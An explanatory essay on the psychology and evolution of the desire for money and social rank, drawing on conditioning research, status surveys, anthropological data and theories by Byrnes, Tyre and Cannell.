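People may store money for needs they expect to have later, and pigeons do something similar on a small scale. When DeFulio and colleagues required more pecks to reach an exchange period, the birds saved more tokens before cashing them in. They could do this without being attached to the tokens, just as a person who lives far from a bank may take out more cash on each visit.

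Storing has a limit. Suppose an agent spends one coin a day on a meal worth 10, and values a reward a tenth less for each day it has to wait. It is full today, so the first coin it saves will buy tomorrow's meal, the second the next day's, and so on.

| Coin saved | Value today of the meal it will buy |
|---|---|
| 1st | 9.00 |
| 10th | 3.49 |
| 21st | 1.09 |
| 22nd | 0.98 |
| 50th | 0.05 |

All the coins the agent could ever save are worth no more than 90 in total. If it counts the effort of earning a coin as a loss of 1, it will save 21 coins and stop. People more patient than the agent would save far more. Someone who expects to live another thirty years on $40,000 a year needs $1.2 million, leaving aside interest and inflation. Fear of illness or a wish to provide for children would raise the figure. Storing therefore fits the answers of the majority in the 33-country survey, who named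 a limit that few of them will ever reach.

Money also serves many needs, and at least one of them is nearly always unmet. Suppose each need is pressing a fifth of the time, independently of the others. Something that serves one need is then useful 20% of the time, something that serves ten is useful 89% of the time, and something that serves twenty is useful 99% of the time. This is the arithmetic behind Skinner's argument, and it explains why people want money much more steadily than they want food.

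A steady desire can still have a limit. A person with enough savings to meet all twenty needs whenever they arise has no use for more money, even though one of those needs is pressing at almost any moment. Pooling removes the limit only if the pool contains something people can never buy enough of, or if new needs keep entering it. The insatiability must therefore come from something other than pooling, perhaps the expanding range of things to buy that Witt described, or the desire for rank.

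Caching is the only one of the three that could make people want money they have no use for, now or later. In the coin example, the rule stores one number for a coin regardless of how many the agent already has, so the hundredth coin is worth 8.75, as much as the first. A more sophisticated learner could store different values for having one coin and having a hundred, and would gradually learn that the hundredth makes little difference. Burk and colleagues' planning model tracks the number of tokens this way. But a person can learn what it is like to have $10 million only by having it, so most people would have to extrapolate from the amounts they know.

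Most people in the survey turned down the $100 billion prize, so they can't have relied on cached values alone. Perhaps the question made them think about what they would do with the money. In the chocolate experiments too, participants accumulated less after considering how much they needed. People may rely on cached values until someone asks them to think, and then switch to planning. The psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley drew a related distinction between money as a tool and money as a drug.

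If a government declared a banknote worthless and refused to exchange it, a person who was storing or pooling would lose interest in it at once. A person with a cached value might still feel a pang at throwing it away, even knowing it was worthless.

### Whether acquired value lasts

Rigoli reports that animals gradually stop working for a conditioned reinforcer if they keep experiencing it without the innate reward. Psychologists call this extinction, and the learning rule predicts it. If the coin is worth 8.75 and the shops stop accepting it, $R$ becomes 0. The coin's value then falls to 4.375 after the first refusal, 2.19 after the second and below 0.01 after the tenth.

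This makes it hard to explain Mill's miser by caching. The miser never spends his money, so it brings him no food, comfort or pleasure except that of having it. Caching can preserve his desire for a while after its original reason has gone, but on a simple reading of the rule, the desire should then fade. Mill claimed that it can instead grow as other desires fall away. This is even harder to explain, because the basic rule moves a value towards the reward that follows and never past it. If a coin buys meals worth 10, for example, the rule can't raise the coin's value to 11.

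For most well-off people the problem is much less serious, because their money still buys things they enjoy. If a coin buys a meal worth 10 on every second occasion and nothing on the others, its value settles into a cycle between 3.3 and 6.7 instead of fading away. Someone with a large income might find half of what they buy disappointing and still have a fairly strong desire for money, though a weaker one than when they were poor. Under the rule, people learn from the rewards they actually get, so spending money on things that matter less should gradually teach them that money matters less.

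The miser might be getting a different kind of reward. Rats learn to prefer options that produce a safety signal, a cue that a shock they would otherwise expect isn't coming. For someone who grew up poor, a bank balance could be a safety signal, because the disasters they expect don't happen while it is there. Money would then stay rewarding, even unspent, for as long as the miser expected disaster, and he would have little chance to discover that he could have managed with less. This is only a conjecture about misers, and researchers have not established that animals want safety signals for their own sake.

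Extinction may also be less complete than it appears. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one chamber may respond again when experimenters present the cue in another chamber, or in the same one after some time has passed. Acquired value could survive in the same way. A retired trader who had lost interest in money might want it again when visiting the old office. But these results concern automatic responses, and Rigoli says it is an open question whether the same holds for the things animals work for.

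Allport would have rejected the assumption that motives need continued reward. He pointed out that a single accident or bereavement can leave someone with a lifelong phobia, even if nothing like it happens again. But a phobia is a poor model for the love of money. Someone who avoids dogs rarely gets the chance to learn that most are harmless, while someone who pursues money handles it constantly and so has many chances to learn whether it is still rewarding.

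Another objection is that the results of Parkinson and colleagues may hold only after enough training. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food tend to stop pressing it once the food loses its value, unless they were trained for a long time. Rigoli thinks the same might be true of conditioned reinforcement, though nobody has tested it. Even if it is, that would hardly weaken the learned account of money, since adults have usually had decades of practice with money.

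Sensitivity to a reward's value may not change steadily with training, though. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats to press a lever for between 2 and 31 days, then gave them an hour to eat the food they had been earning before a test. The rats took account of the food's lower value only in the middle stages of training, not early or late. So persistence in a devaluation test doesn't always come from a long-established habit. Some animals may persist because they have not yet learned which action leads to which result, and more experience might correct that.

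### Learning to want rank

Most of this evidence concerns lights, tones and tokens. Rank is harder to fit into the account because an animal can't see or hear it. Conditioning could attach value to signs of rank, such as a compliment, a title or a larger office, if these have regularly come before other rewards. But to want rank itself, a person would also have to notice what the signs have in common. Rigoli suggests that the brain might do this, though he stresses that the idea is speculative. For example, someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents may conclude that they value respect for tradition, and then pursue it in new situations.

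People may also learn what to want by watching others. In a study by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek, children aged three to five received a plastic disc whenever they got an answer right. At first, the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children had done to get them. Afterwards, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli regards this and similar studies as the best evidence that people can adopt other people's ends by imitation, because the discs never led to anything else the children wanted. If he is right, a child in a family that talks constantly about money could learn to want it before spending any.

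The children in the disc study might have wanted discs because other children had them and they did not, which would make the study evidence of a comparative drive as much as of imitation. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the watching children as many discs as the others had received, then seeing whether they would still work for more.

The learned account has particular trouble explaining why people care how their rank compares with others'. Under the learning rule, a title gains value from the rewards that have followed it, whatever titles other people hold. If a firm made everyone a director, an existing director whose desire for the title was purely learned should keep valuing it until it stopped bringing the same rewards. People can learn that being ahead brings rewards, for instance if their firm gives its best projects to whoever is on top. But they should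 then care about being ahead only as far as it has brought rewards, or seemed to, for them or for people they have watched. Mill thought that money had no natural appeal, but he made a partial exception for power and fame. He thought they give some immediate pleasure that at least seems natural, though he attributed most of their attraction to how they help people get everything else.

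## The evolved account of a drive to stand above others

Mill's partial exception for power and fame allows for a desire that nobody has to learn. According to the economist Erzo Luttmer, Arthur Pigou approvingly quoted Mill's remark that "men do not desire to be rich, but richer than other men". The evolved account attributes such a desire to a drive to stand above others. A girl who wins a race enjoys being ahead before she knows whether winning leads to anything, much as a baby enjoys sweetness.

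### Why selection could favour wanting more than others have

People need roughly the same amount of food whatever their neighbours eat, but their chances of finding partners and allies depend on how they compare with others, because people choose between candidates. Suppose ten hunters live in a camp and only the best five find partners. One of them is content to bring home 5 kg of meat a day, which is enough to find a partner as long as most of the others bring home less. If the others all improve to 6 kg, he eats as well as before but has no children. A hunter who wants to bring home more than the others would respond by hunting for longer, and would have a better chance of finding a partner. If children partly inherit that motive, it becomes more common, and also harder to satisfy because more of the competitors share it.

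What earns respect varies between societies, and might be hunting in one and land or public speaking in another. A child born with a taste for hunting would do badly among farmers, but one born wanting rank could find out what earns it locally and pursue that. A plausible evolved account therefore includes a lot of learning, because evolution makes being ahead rewarding but people have to learn how to get ahead in their own society.

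This argument gives a reason why people's targets would move. A hunter with a comparative drive raises his target whenever his rivals improve, even if his own needs haven't changed. The argument doesn't require the drive to be unlimited. Competing takes time and can lead to injury, so selection should favour people who give up when the time or risk is too great.

### Dominance, prestige and children

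*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) describes two ways to gain rank. Dominance is the ability to harm others, and prestige is the ability to benefit them. People give way to a dominant man to avoid a fight, and they defer to a prestigious one because they hope for his help. The two often overlap, since a strong man can use his strength to hurt people or to help them.

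Von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2011), in *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, compared fighting ability and community influence among Tsimane men in Bolivia. Men who were more likely to win a fight had more children within marriage than other men their age. Men with more influence in the community also had more children within marriage, and fewer of their children died. Both kinds of men got support from allies and deference from competitors. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, a review of research on the Tsimane, reports that both also had more extramarital affairs.

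To find out how general this is, von Rueden and Jaeggi pooled 288 results from 46 studies of 33 nonindustrial societies. Their measures of status were strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence, and their measures of reproductive success included numbers of wives, births and surviving children. The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, and it was about the same for all four measures of status. This fits a general desire for rank better than a separate desire for each thing that confers it.

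A correlation of 0.19 means that status accounts for about 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success. For male rank and mating success in other primates, von Rueden and Jaeggi report 0.80. Both figures are on a scale that stretches large correlations, and 0.80 on that scale is an ordinary correlation of about 0.66, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, but still large. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that the gap may exist because humans depend on each other more for food, form coalitions against would-be rulers, or leave more of the choice of mate to women.

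Even a small advantage can change a species if it lasts for enough generations. But the pooled studies measured men's status, not how much they wanted it. A strong and healthy man might have both more influence and more children without caring about influence. The studies also left out women, whose reasons for seeking status may differ. The evidence shows that a desire for status could have helped men have more children, but not that selection produced that desire.

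### Whether the desire for status is a fundamental motive

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed psychologists' evidence on the desire itself. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person gets from others, which is roughly what von Rueden and Jaeggi call prestige. They exclude dominance, because few if any scholars think that people have a basic need to gain influence through fear. They also separate status from power, since a supervisor who got his job through his uncle may be able to fire people who have no respect for him.

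Anderson and colleagues call a motive fundamental if it meets four conditions:

1. Satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, and not only passing moods.
2. It produces a wide range of behaviour in many settings.
3. It does not derive from another motive, as a desire for ice cream derives from hunger.
4. It occurs in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

On the first condition, people whose peers respected them more were happier, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45 across several kinds of group. Two other findings make it less likely that this is only because happier people attract respect. Business students' well-being rose when they moved into jobs where they had more status than they'd had among their classmates, and fell when they had less. In an experiment, people asked to imagine talking to someone of low standing reported higher well-being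 afterwards than people asked to imagine talking to someone of high standing.

The behaviour varies too. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a more impressive job title. When participants in a laboratory group could choose their rank, 88% wanted to be first or second. In groups people already belonged to, such as workplaces and sports teams, only 55% wanted to be at or near the top. Anderson and colleagues reply that people seem to choose a lower rank when they think the group expects it of them, which would mean that some of the contentment people express about their rank is politeness.

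A study of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries bears on whether the drive for status is universal. In every region, people who felt respected were happier. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little other cross-cultural research on status.

### Positional goods and a group of ten people

Long before these studies, economists had described how people buy things to get ahead of each other. In 1899, Thorstein Veblen coined the phrase "conspicuous consumption" for buying things mainly to display wealth. Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) and compared economic competition to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. In 1985, Robert Frank argued that the best workers accept lower pay to stay in a firm where they stand out. He used this to explain why the most productive workers in a firm tend to earn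 less than they contribute and the least productive more, though firms might also pay people similarly because they can't measure each person's contribution.

A small example shows why no amount of money satisfies a drive for rank. Ten people earn $20,000, $24,000, $30,000, $35,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $80,000, $120,000 and $200,000. Each person's rank score is the number of people who earn less than they do, divided by nine, so the lowest earner scores 0 and the highest scores 1. Maya, one of the ten, earns $50,000.

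| What changes | Maya's income | Her place | Her rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50,000 | 5th | 0.56 |
| Every income doubles | $100,000 | 5th | 0.56 |
| Only Maya's income doubles | $100,000 | 3rd | 0.78 |
| Every income except Maya's doubles | $50,000 | 8th | 0.22 |

When all the incomes double, Maya can buy twice as much (if prices stay the same), but her score for rank doesn't change. When only hers doubles, she gains 0.22 and the two people she overtakes lose 0.11 each. The ten scores always add up to 5, so economic growth can't raise the total. An income of $100,000 might put Maya third or fifth, depending on what the others earn, so she can't settle on a sum that would be enough.

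If people cared only about rank, those at the top of a group that never changes should stop trying to rise. The person with $200,000 already has a score of 1, and another million wouldn't raise it. People at the top might still want a bigger lead for safety, especially if the person in second place is catching up. They might also start comparing themselves with the top earners of other groups, or comparing this year's income with last year's.

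If people care about the size of their lead as well as their rank, even the top earner can always gain satisfaction by extending that lead. Suppose satisfaction depends on a person's income divided by the average income of the others. The top earner has about four times that average and could have five or ten times. Doubling every income would still leave everyone's satisfaction unchanged, but satisfaction would have no maximum. "Wanting to be ahead" could therefore mean a desire that first place satisfies or one that can never be fully satisfied, and the argument from selection doesn't establish which.

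Some evidence suggests that gaining status strengthens the desire for it. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Blader and Chen told randomly chosen participants in a negotiation that they were among the most respected people in their industry. These participants then cared more about getting respect from the other side than a control group did. In an experiment by Willer, people who learned that their group considered them highly prestigious gave more to a shared fund in the next round, while those told they had middling prestige gave less.

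A role in a single negotiation is very different from a career, and Willer's participants may have been grateful. Other researchers found that people would pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it, so those at the top may be trying to keep what they have. Still, these participants seemed to care more about respect once they had it, whereas people care less about food once they are full.

### Choosing between more money and more than others

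Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people whether they would give up income to earn more than others. According to Harvard Magazine, they surveyed 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 in a world where others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 in a world where others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both. The first option would buy half as much, but 48% chose it.

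People's choices depend on the amounts involved. Overcoming Bias, a blog by the economist Robin Hanson, reports another version in which only 33% chose $50,000 over $100,000. When both worlds were four times richer, 48% chose $200,000 over $400,000. This fits Keynes's division of needs, since someone with $200,000 has already met their absolute needs and can more easily give up income for rank. But according to the blog's *Mea Culpa*, Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey found no significant effect of respondents' own income on their answers.

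People cared much more about being ahead in some things than in others. In the 1998 paper, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods, and holiday time was the least positional. Health and safety ranked low in 2005. Anderson and colleagues take this as evidence for a status motive, because other people can see a salary or a car but not how many days off someone has. But someone who cared only about the outcomes of contests for partners and jobs would give much the same answers, since attractive and intelligent people tend to win those contests, whereas a neighbour's long holiday doesn't shorten anyone else's.

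These choices are also hypothetical. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on the survey's design and how much respondents know, and that people's real choices show an interest in what their income buys. Few people who are offered double their salary first ask how it would affect other people's pay. But a real job offer rarely changes what others earn, so accepting a higher salary usually brings both money and rank.

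In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) asked about status itself. They told 715 Americans to imagine that status ran from 1 to 7. One group imagined having a status of 5 while the others averaged 6. A second group imagined that the others averaged 4, and the participant's own status varied between versions of the question. Each person answered only one version.

| Own status in the second group | Share who chose it |
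|---|---|
| 5.00 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 27% |

Anderson and Hildreth summarise such answers with a number called the degree of positionality, $\gamma$. Write $x$ for a person's own status and $\bar{x}$ for the average status of the others. For someone who finds groups A and B equally attractive,

$$\gamma = \frac{\ln(x_B/x_A)}{\ln(\bar{x}_B/\bar{x}_A)}.$$

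The formula follows if satisfaction is proportional to $x/\bar{x}^{\,\gamma}$. When $\gamma$ is 0, other people's status makes no difference, and when it is 1, only the ratio of a person's own status to other people's matters. A person who would accept a fall from 5 to 4.08, but no further, has a $\gamma$ of 0.5. The average $\gamma$ was 0.52. For someone with that average $\gamma$, doubling everybody's status would raise satisfaction by about 40%, compared with 100% for someone who cares only about their own status and zero for someone who cares only about the ratio.

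Anderson and Hildreth conclude that people want more status than others and will give up some of their own to get it. The first four rows of the table support this, but the last three don't, because in those rows the participant would be below average in either group. People who chose a status of 3.67 among others with 4 may have disliked being far behind, or answered carelessly. In the first row, a quarter of people declined to be above the others even though it required no sacrifice.

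In a laboratory experiment, Anderson and Hildreth gave 226 students false feedback about how much status their group had granted them and the other members. Students with high status felt better when the others had low status than when everyone's was high, although the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). When everyone's status was equal, the students felt no better if it was high than if it was low. They infer that only relative status mattered. The absence of a difference is weak evidence for that conclusion, and their survey contradicts it, since participants there cared about absolute status too.

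### Income rank and life satisfaction

If people have a comparative drive, income should make them happier mainly by raising their rank. Boyce, Brown and Moore tested this in *Money and Happiness* (2010), using data on about 12,000 British adults, according to Time. They ranked each person's income among people of the same sex, age or education, or from the same area. Rank predicted life satisfaction, while neither income itself nor the average income of the comparison group had any further effect. Time quotes their suggestion that people might care whether they are the second or eighth best paid in their group.

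Boyce and colleagues also found that people give more weight to those above them than to those below, as Bownds (2010) reports in *More detail on money and happiness*. Suppose, for illustration, that each person above Maya counts twice as much as each person below. Her score is then the number below her divided by the sum of that number and twice the number above. In fifth place she has five people below and four above, so her score falls from 0.56 to 5/13, or 0.38. Rising from tenth place to ninth would now add only 0.06, while rising from second to first would add 0.20. On this formula each step up is worth more than the one before, whereas most things are worth less the more of them a person has. Someone who has just won a promotion would therefore have a stronger reason to want the next.

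Other studies agree that relative income matters. Anderson and colleagues cite Danish and American research in which people with higher incomes than others in their area were happier, whether the area was a neighbourhood of a few hundred households or a whole state. There is less agreement that absolute income has no effect. *Income and Happiness in the United States*, which compared people with others of their own age, found that both affected happiness, but relative income mattered more. Britain may also be unusual, since *Income-comparison Attitudes in the US and the UK* (Shigeoka and Yamada, 2016) found that British respondents compared incomes more than Americans did.

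Killingsworth's data are also hard to explain by national rank alone. Near the top of a national income distribution, doubling an income moves a person up only a few percentiles. If only national rank mattered, gains in well-being should shrink among high earners, yet well-being kept rising by almost the same amount with each doubling. High earners may compare themselves with other high earners, and a doubling could still take them past many of those rivals. That would reconcile the rank hypothesis with the data but make it harder to test, because researchers rarely know whom people compare themselves with.

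An evolved drive might not track rank accurately. In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson suggests that people evolved to judge their overall rank by their absolute wealth. This worked before the industrial revolution, when average wealth differed little between societies. Now nearly everyone in rich countries is wealthy by past standards, so nearly everyone feels high-ranked. Hanson also thinks that people who already have some signs of status gain more from acquiring further ones, so feeling high-ranked should make people seek status harder. If he is right, doubling all ten incomes in Maya's group would make everyone more eager for rank. His theory also implies that absolute income matters, contrary to what Boyce and colleagues found. Hanson cites longer lives, smaller families and less violence as support, but each of these has other possible causes, and he was fitting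 the theory to trends he already knew.

### Foragers who mock the ambitious

Humans spent most of their history as foragers, and many of the forager groups studied by anthropologists are strongly egalitarian. *Status does not predict stress*, a study of Hadza women in Tanzania, notes that hunter-gatherers commonly tease, ostracize and insult people who seek high status. If our ancestors did the same, high rank may have brought them little benefit, and so selection for a drive to reach it would have been weak.

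Von Rueden and Jaeggi designed their analysis to test this objection. If it were right, status should have had less effect on reproduction among foragers than among other groups. The effect was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who grow crops in garden plots, 0.18 for farmers who use ploughs and 0.29 for herders, and the differences were not statistically significant. A study of 90 populations, *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, similarly found that inequality in numbers of children varied little with how people got their food.

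The average for foragers may hide differences between societies. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* points out that among the Batek of Malaysia, neither sharing nor success in getting food predicted how many children people had. The link is also unclear among the Hadza, although men with better reputations as hunters had younger wives. Rank doesn't have to involve wealth. *Polygyny without wealth* found that among the BaYaka of Central Africa, men who were more popular in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives.

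The mockery could count as evidence for the drive, since people would hardly need to tease successful hunters for boasting if hunters never wanted to boast. But this shows only that some people seek rank, and the same customs suggest that others strongly dislike being below them. A drive to avoid being outranked would fit the foragers at least as well as a drive to outrank everyone, and unlike that drive, it could be satisfied among equals.

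Differences between cultures are a milder problem for the evolved account. In an experiment in five countries, people gave up money to win status in the form of applause, but how much they gave up depended on the country. An innate drive can vary like this, just as hunger leads to different cuisines and mealtimes. But the more culture determines how strongly people want rank, the less the drive explains.

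### Whether people want rank only for what it brings

High rank brings influence, help and a better share of scarce goods, so people might want it for those benefits. Anderson and colleagues set out to show that people want status for its own sake, but they tested the desire for status against only one other motive, the need to belong. Respected people were happier even after researchers controlled for how well liked they were. People also risked some popularity to raise their standing, for example by boasting or refusing to ask for help. This is good evidence that people don't want status only as a way to be liked, but it doesn't rule out that they want it because it gets them better jobs, partners or treatment.

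The applause experiment comes closer, because applause from strangers gets people nothing else. But the learned account can explain that too. Skinner thought people learn to value approval the same way they learn to value money. An adult who wants rank for its own sake could have been born with that desire or learned it.

The argument from universality has the same weakness. Anderson and colleagues themselves say that one could expect a widespread desire for status even without the evolutionary argument, because every known society has differences in rank and rewards the people at the top. Children everywhere could therefore learn that high rank brings rewards. Even people who think the desire is partly innate disagree about what evolved. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that "status" is the wrong level at which to look for an innate drive.

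## Mixed accounts in which learning extends evolved rewards

Babies like sweetness innately, but children have to learn that cakes are sweet and that bakeries sell them. An adult who crosses town for a cake is acting on both an innate reward and a good deal of learning. The desire for money and status may also combine the two, and several theorists have tried to work out which parts of it are innate.

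### A reward for being thought well of

Byrnes thinks evolution gave people a reward for being thought well of, which he calls approval reward. People feel pleasure when a friend, or someone they admire, seems to have good feelings about them, and displeasure when that person seems to have bad ones. The reward is stronger when the other person seems important, and it doesn't work normally with people they regard as enemies. Byrnes suspects a small circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces it, but he admits that this is speculative and that nobody has identified the cells he has in mind.

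People have to learn what wins approval where they live. A 13-year-old may copy the clothes of 17-year-olds and avoid anything a 40-year-old would wear, because it's the older teenagers' opinion that matters. Byrnes also thinks that imagining approval produces a faint version of the same reward. He noticed that when someone important to him complimented one of his blog posts, he wanted to reread the post at once, and concluded that he was picturing that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

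Imagined approval helps explain how a feeling that begins in face-to-face contact could sustain an ambition for years. A violinist practising alone can picture an audience, and someone posting on an online forum can enjoy the respect of people they have never seen.

Approval reward differs from a comparative drive because ten friends can all admire each other, but only one can be first. Still, people often win admiration by standing out. If a firm makes everyone a director, an existing director can immediately see that the title will no longer impress anyone, so it would lose much of its appeal for her even if she had no interest in rank itself. The purely learned account does not easily explain such a quick change.

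Byrnes argues that this reward must be innate. He thinks people do things either because doing them keeps bringing an innate reward within a second or so, or because they have a result consciously in mind, as when someone goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. People who enjoy a compliment are rarely thinking about its long-term benefits, so he concludes that feeling liked must be innately rewarding in itself.

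Byrnes's argument works only if learned values fade quickly without a prompt innate reward, and researchers don't know whether they do. In the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, the cue kept its value for the rats after the sugar water had lost its own. Compliments could keep their value in the same way, especially since invitations and job offers still sometimes follow them.

In approval reward, as Byrnes describes it, nothing satisfies the desire for approval the way a full stomach satisfies hunger. The desire could therefore be unlimited, but that doesn't explain why someone who already has plenty of admirers would put much effort into finding more.

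### Whether evolution made status itself a goal

Eli Tyre, who has debated the question with Byrnes online, thinks evolution may have done more than make people want things close to the senses, such as the taste of sugar. He was responding to a common argument that evolution could do only that, because it couldn't make people want something as abstract as genetic success. This would explain why people don't try to spread their genes as widely as possible and happily use contraception.

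In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Tyre presents status as a counterexample, since it is abstract too, yet many people make plans lasting years to get it. He contrasts it with sexual attraction. A man who learns that a woman is infertile doesn't usually find her less attractive, which suggests that evolution gave him a taste for certain kinds of appearance rather than for fertility. But Tyre can't name any sights or sounds associated with status that people would still want if they carried no prestige. The signs of status differ between subcultures, and people keep up as they change.

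Byrnes replies that a person can want many prestigious things without having a concept of status. A boy might want to sit at the popular table at lunch, and at dinner dream of becoming a film star. Both futures appeal to him because he imagines people admiring him in them, but he may never notice what they have in common. Tyre answers that people pursue prestige so reliably, and in such different forms, that some concept of it probably guides their plans.

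A secret rank might distinguish between these views. Suppose a chess website tells a player that she is fortieth in the world but will never reveal anyone's name. If she wants status itself, she has a reason to climb to thirtieth. If she wants approval, she has a reason only to the extent that she imagines people being impressed. She could easily imagine that, so the experimenter would also need a way to measure or prevent it.

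Tyre acknowledged that his argument might rest on an after-the-fact definition, because people may simply use the word "status" for whatever humans turned out to pursue. One reader made a similar point, saying he hadn't started wanting to be groomed when he learned that grooming marks status in some primates.

Tyre's list of possible misfires includes arguing with strangers on the internet, mastering an obscure hobby and playing the hero in a computer game. The villagers who cheer for the hero in a game can't admire anyone, so their cheers would satisfy a drive that responds to apparent or imagined admiration, but not one that tracks real status accurately. The appeal of such games therefore favours Byrnes's account a little, although people also play them for the challenge and the story.

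### Status as a means to influence

Jacob Cannell thinks people want status because it brings empowerment, by which he means influence over the future states of the world. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he uses empowerment to explain the drives for power, knowledge and social status, and includes money because more money brings more options. He draws on a hypothesis by Salge and colleagues that evolution produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal.

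A simple way to measure empowerment is to count the different situations a person could bring about in a given time and take the logarithm. In base 2, someone who could reach any of 8 towns by tonight scores 3, and someone who could reach 16 scores 4. Each doubling of the options adds one point. An agent that valued empowerment measured this way would never have enough, and its satisfaction would follow the same kind of curve that Killingsworth found for income.

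The three proposals differ most clearly about status that brings no influence.

| | What evolution supplied | What people learn | Would they want status without influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Pleasure in approval | What wins approval | Yes, if they felt or imagined admiration |
| Tyre | Status as a goal | What counts as status locally | Yes |
| Cannell | A tendency to seek influence | That status brings influence | Not once they had learned that it brought none |

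Status doesn't always bring influence. In the survey that Anderson and colleagues cited, most office workers said they would give up a raise for a more impressive title. This seems to count against Cannell's theory, because money usually gives people more options than a title does. But a better title can lead to a better job, so some of these workers may have been thinking about future options. Obscure hobbies are harder to explain. The world's leading collector of bottle tops may have the respect of a few hundred other collectors but almost no influence over anything else. Cannell could say that the collector learned to value respect in situations where it did bring influence, and still values it now. That is possible, but it makes his theory much harder to test.

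### Whether differences between people point to innate drives

Byrnes gives three reasons why people might do something that increases their influence. They may have an innate drive to do it, as with sex. They may have learned from experience that it is useful, as with checking the weather forecast. Or they may have worked out, or heard from others, that it is a good idea, which is how people who have never been to prison know to avoid it. He puts status in the first group, partly because people who grow up in the same culture differ so much in how strongly they want it. If seeking status were just a good idea that everyone could learn, he argues, it would be hard to explain why only some people do it.

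By contrast, he treats differences between cultures as a sign that people learned the behaviour. The two views can both hold, since hunger varies in strength from person to person, while recipes vary from country to country. Byrnes suggests that each person's brain produces a desire by multiplying the evidence that other people admire them by a number, $F$, so that people with a high $F$ care a great deal about status and people with a very low $F$ hardly notice it.

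But learning can produce the same differences. Suppose Ana and Ben enjoy approval equally, and each success in impressing people is worth 10 to them. Ana is good-looking and succeeds 80% of the time, while Ben succeeds 20%. Under the simple learning rule, the value of trying to impress people settles around 8 for Ana and 2 for Ben. Suppose instead that both succeed half the time, but Ana's $F$ is 1.6 and Ben's is 0.4. The values are again 8 and 2. An observer who saw only how hard they tried could not tell which explanation was correct.

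Twin studies don't settle the matter either. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in their desire for status, genes probably contribute to it. But genes also affect looks, health and talent, which affect how often people succeed. If Ana inherited her looks, her learned ambition would show up in a twin study as heritable. Byrnes accepts the general point that genes can influence adults by changing their childhood experiences.

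A better test would give Ana and Ben the same rate of success for long enough that both could learn from it, perhaps in an online game where players can't see each other's faces. The difference between them should shrink if it came from experience and remain if it came from $F$. Without evidence like that, variation within a culture is a weak reason to prefer an innate drive as the explanation, because no two people in a culture have had the same experiences. Most adults have learned to read, and few would conclude that evolution built a drive to read because some of them read for pleasure every night and others never do.

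### Getting used to what one has

The three theories of social reward do little to explain why satisfaction fades. Another family of theories starts from hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people to get used to good or bad changes. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites a 1978 study in which lottery winners were no happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. In a later gambling experiment, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on their recent prediction errors. People also tend to prefer pay that rises over time to pay that falls, even when the rising pay adds up to less.

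*Survey Evidence on Habit Formation* (Zhou, 2019) estimates how past spending affects people's satisfaction with what they spend now. *On Habit Formation* (2019), a blog post about the paper, reports that this influence falls by about two thirds a year. Suppose that someone's spending rises permanently by $9,000, and the standard by which they judge it closes two thirds of the gap each year. Their spending would be $3,000 above the standard after one year and $1,000 above it after two. This is only a rough illustration, because Zhou found that people's answers did not fit a simple subtraction of the standard from current spending.

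These standards come mainly from a person's own past, so someone could feel dissatisfied with a large income even if they never learned what anyone else earned. Zhou estimates that other people's past spending accounts for only about 17% of the habit. Keeping up with what others spend now is a separate effect, about equally strong.

Adaptation to income can't be complete, though. If it were, people who had been rich for years would be no happier than people who had been poor for years, but Killingsworth found that well-being keeps rising with income. A return to normal well-being also doesn't prove that a person's standard has changed. *Hedonic Capital* (Oswald, 2006) proposes that people have a stock of something like emotional savings and draw on it after a misfortune, which keeps their well-being fairly stable. This could explain why someone recovers from losing a job even if they haven't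 come to expect less.

### Why a limited brain might judge by comparison

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker ask why natural selection would favour a standard that moves. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that people use to choose between actions. Its readings have upper and lower limits, because a brain can produce only so much pleasure or pain, and it can't register very small differences.

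Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 1, and she can't tell two options apart unless they differ by more than 0.05. If her scale covers 0 to 100 kg of fruit, trees with 10 kg and 14 kg differ by only 0.04, so she has to guess which is better. If the scale covers 5 to 25 kg, the same trees differ by 0.2 and she easily picks the better one. But when a good season brings trees with 60 and 64 kg, both are above the top of this scale and feel equally wonderful. To keep choosing well, she needs the scale to move up, which will make 10 kg feel terrible.

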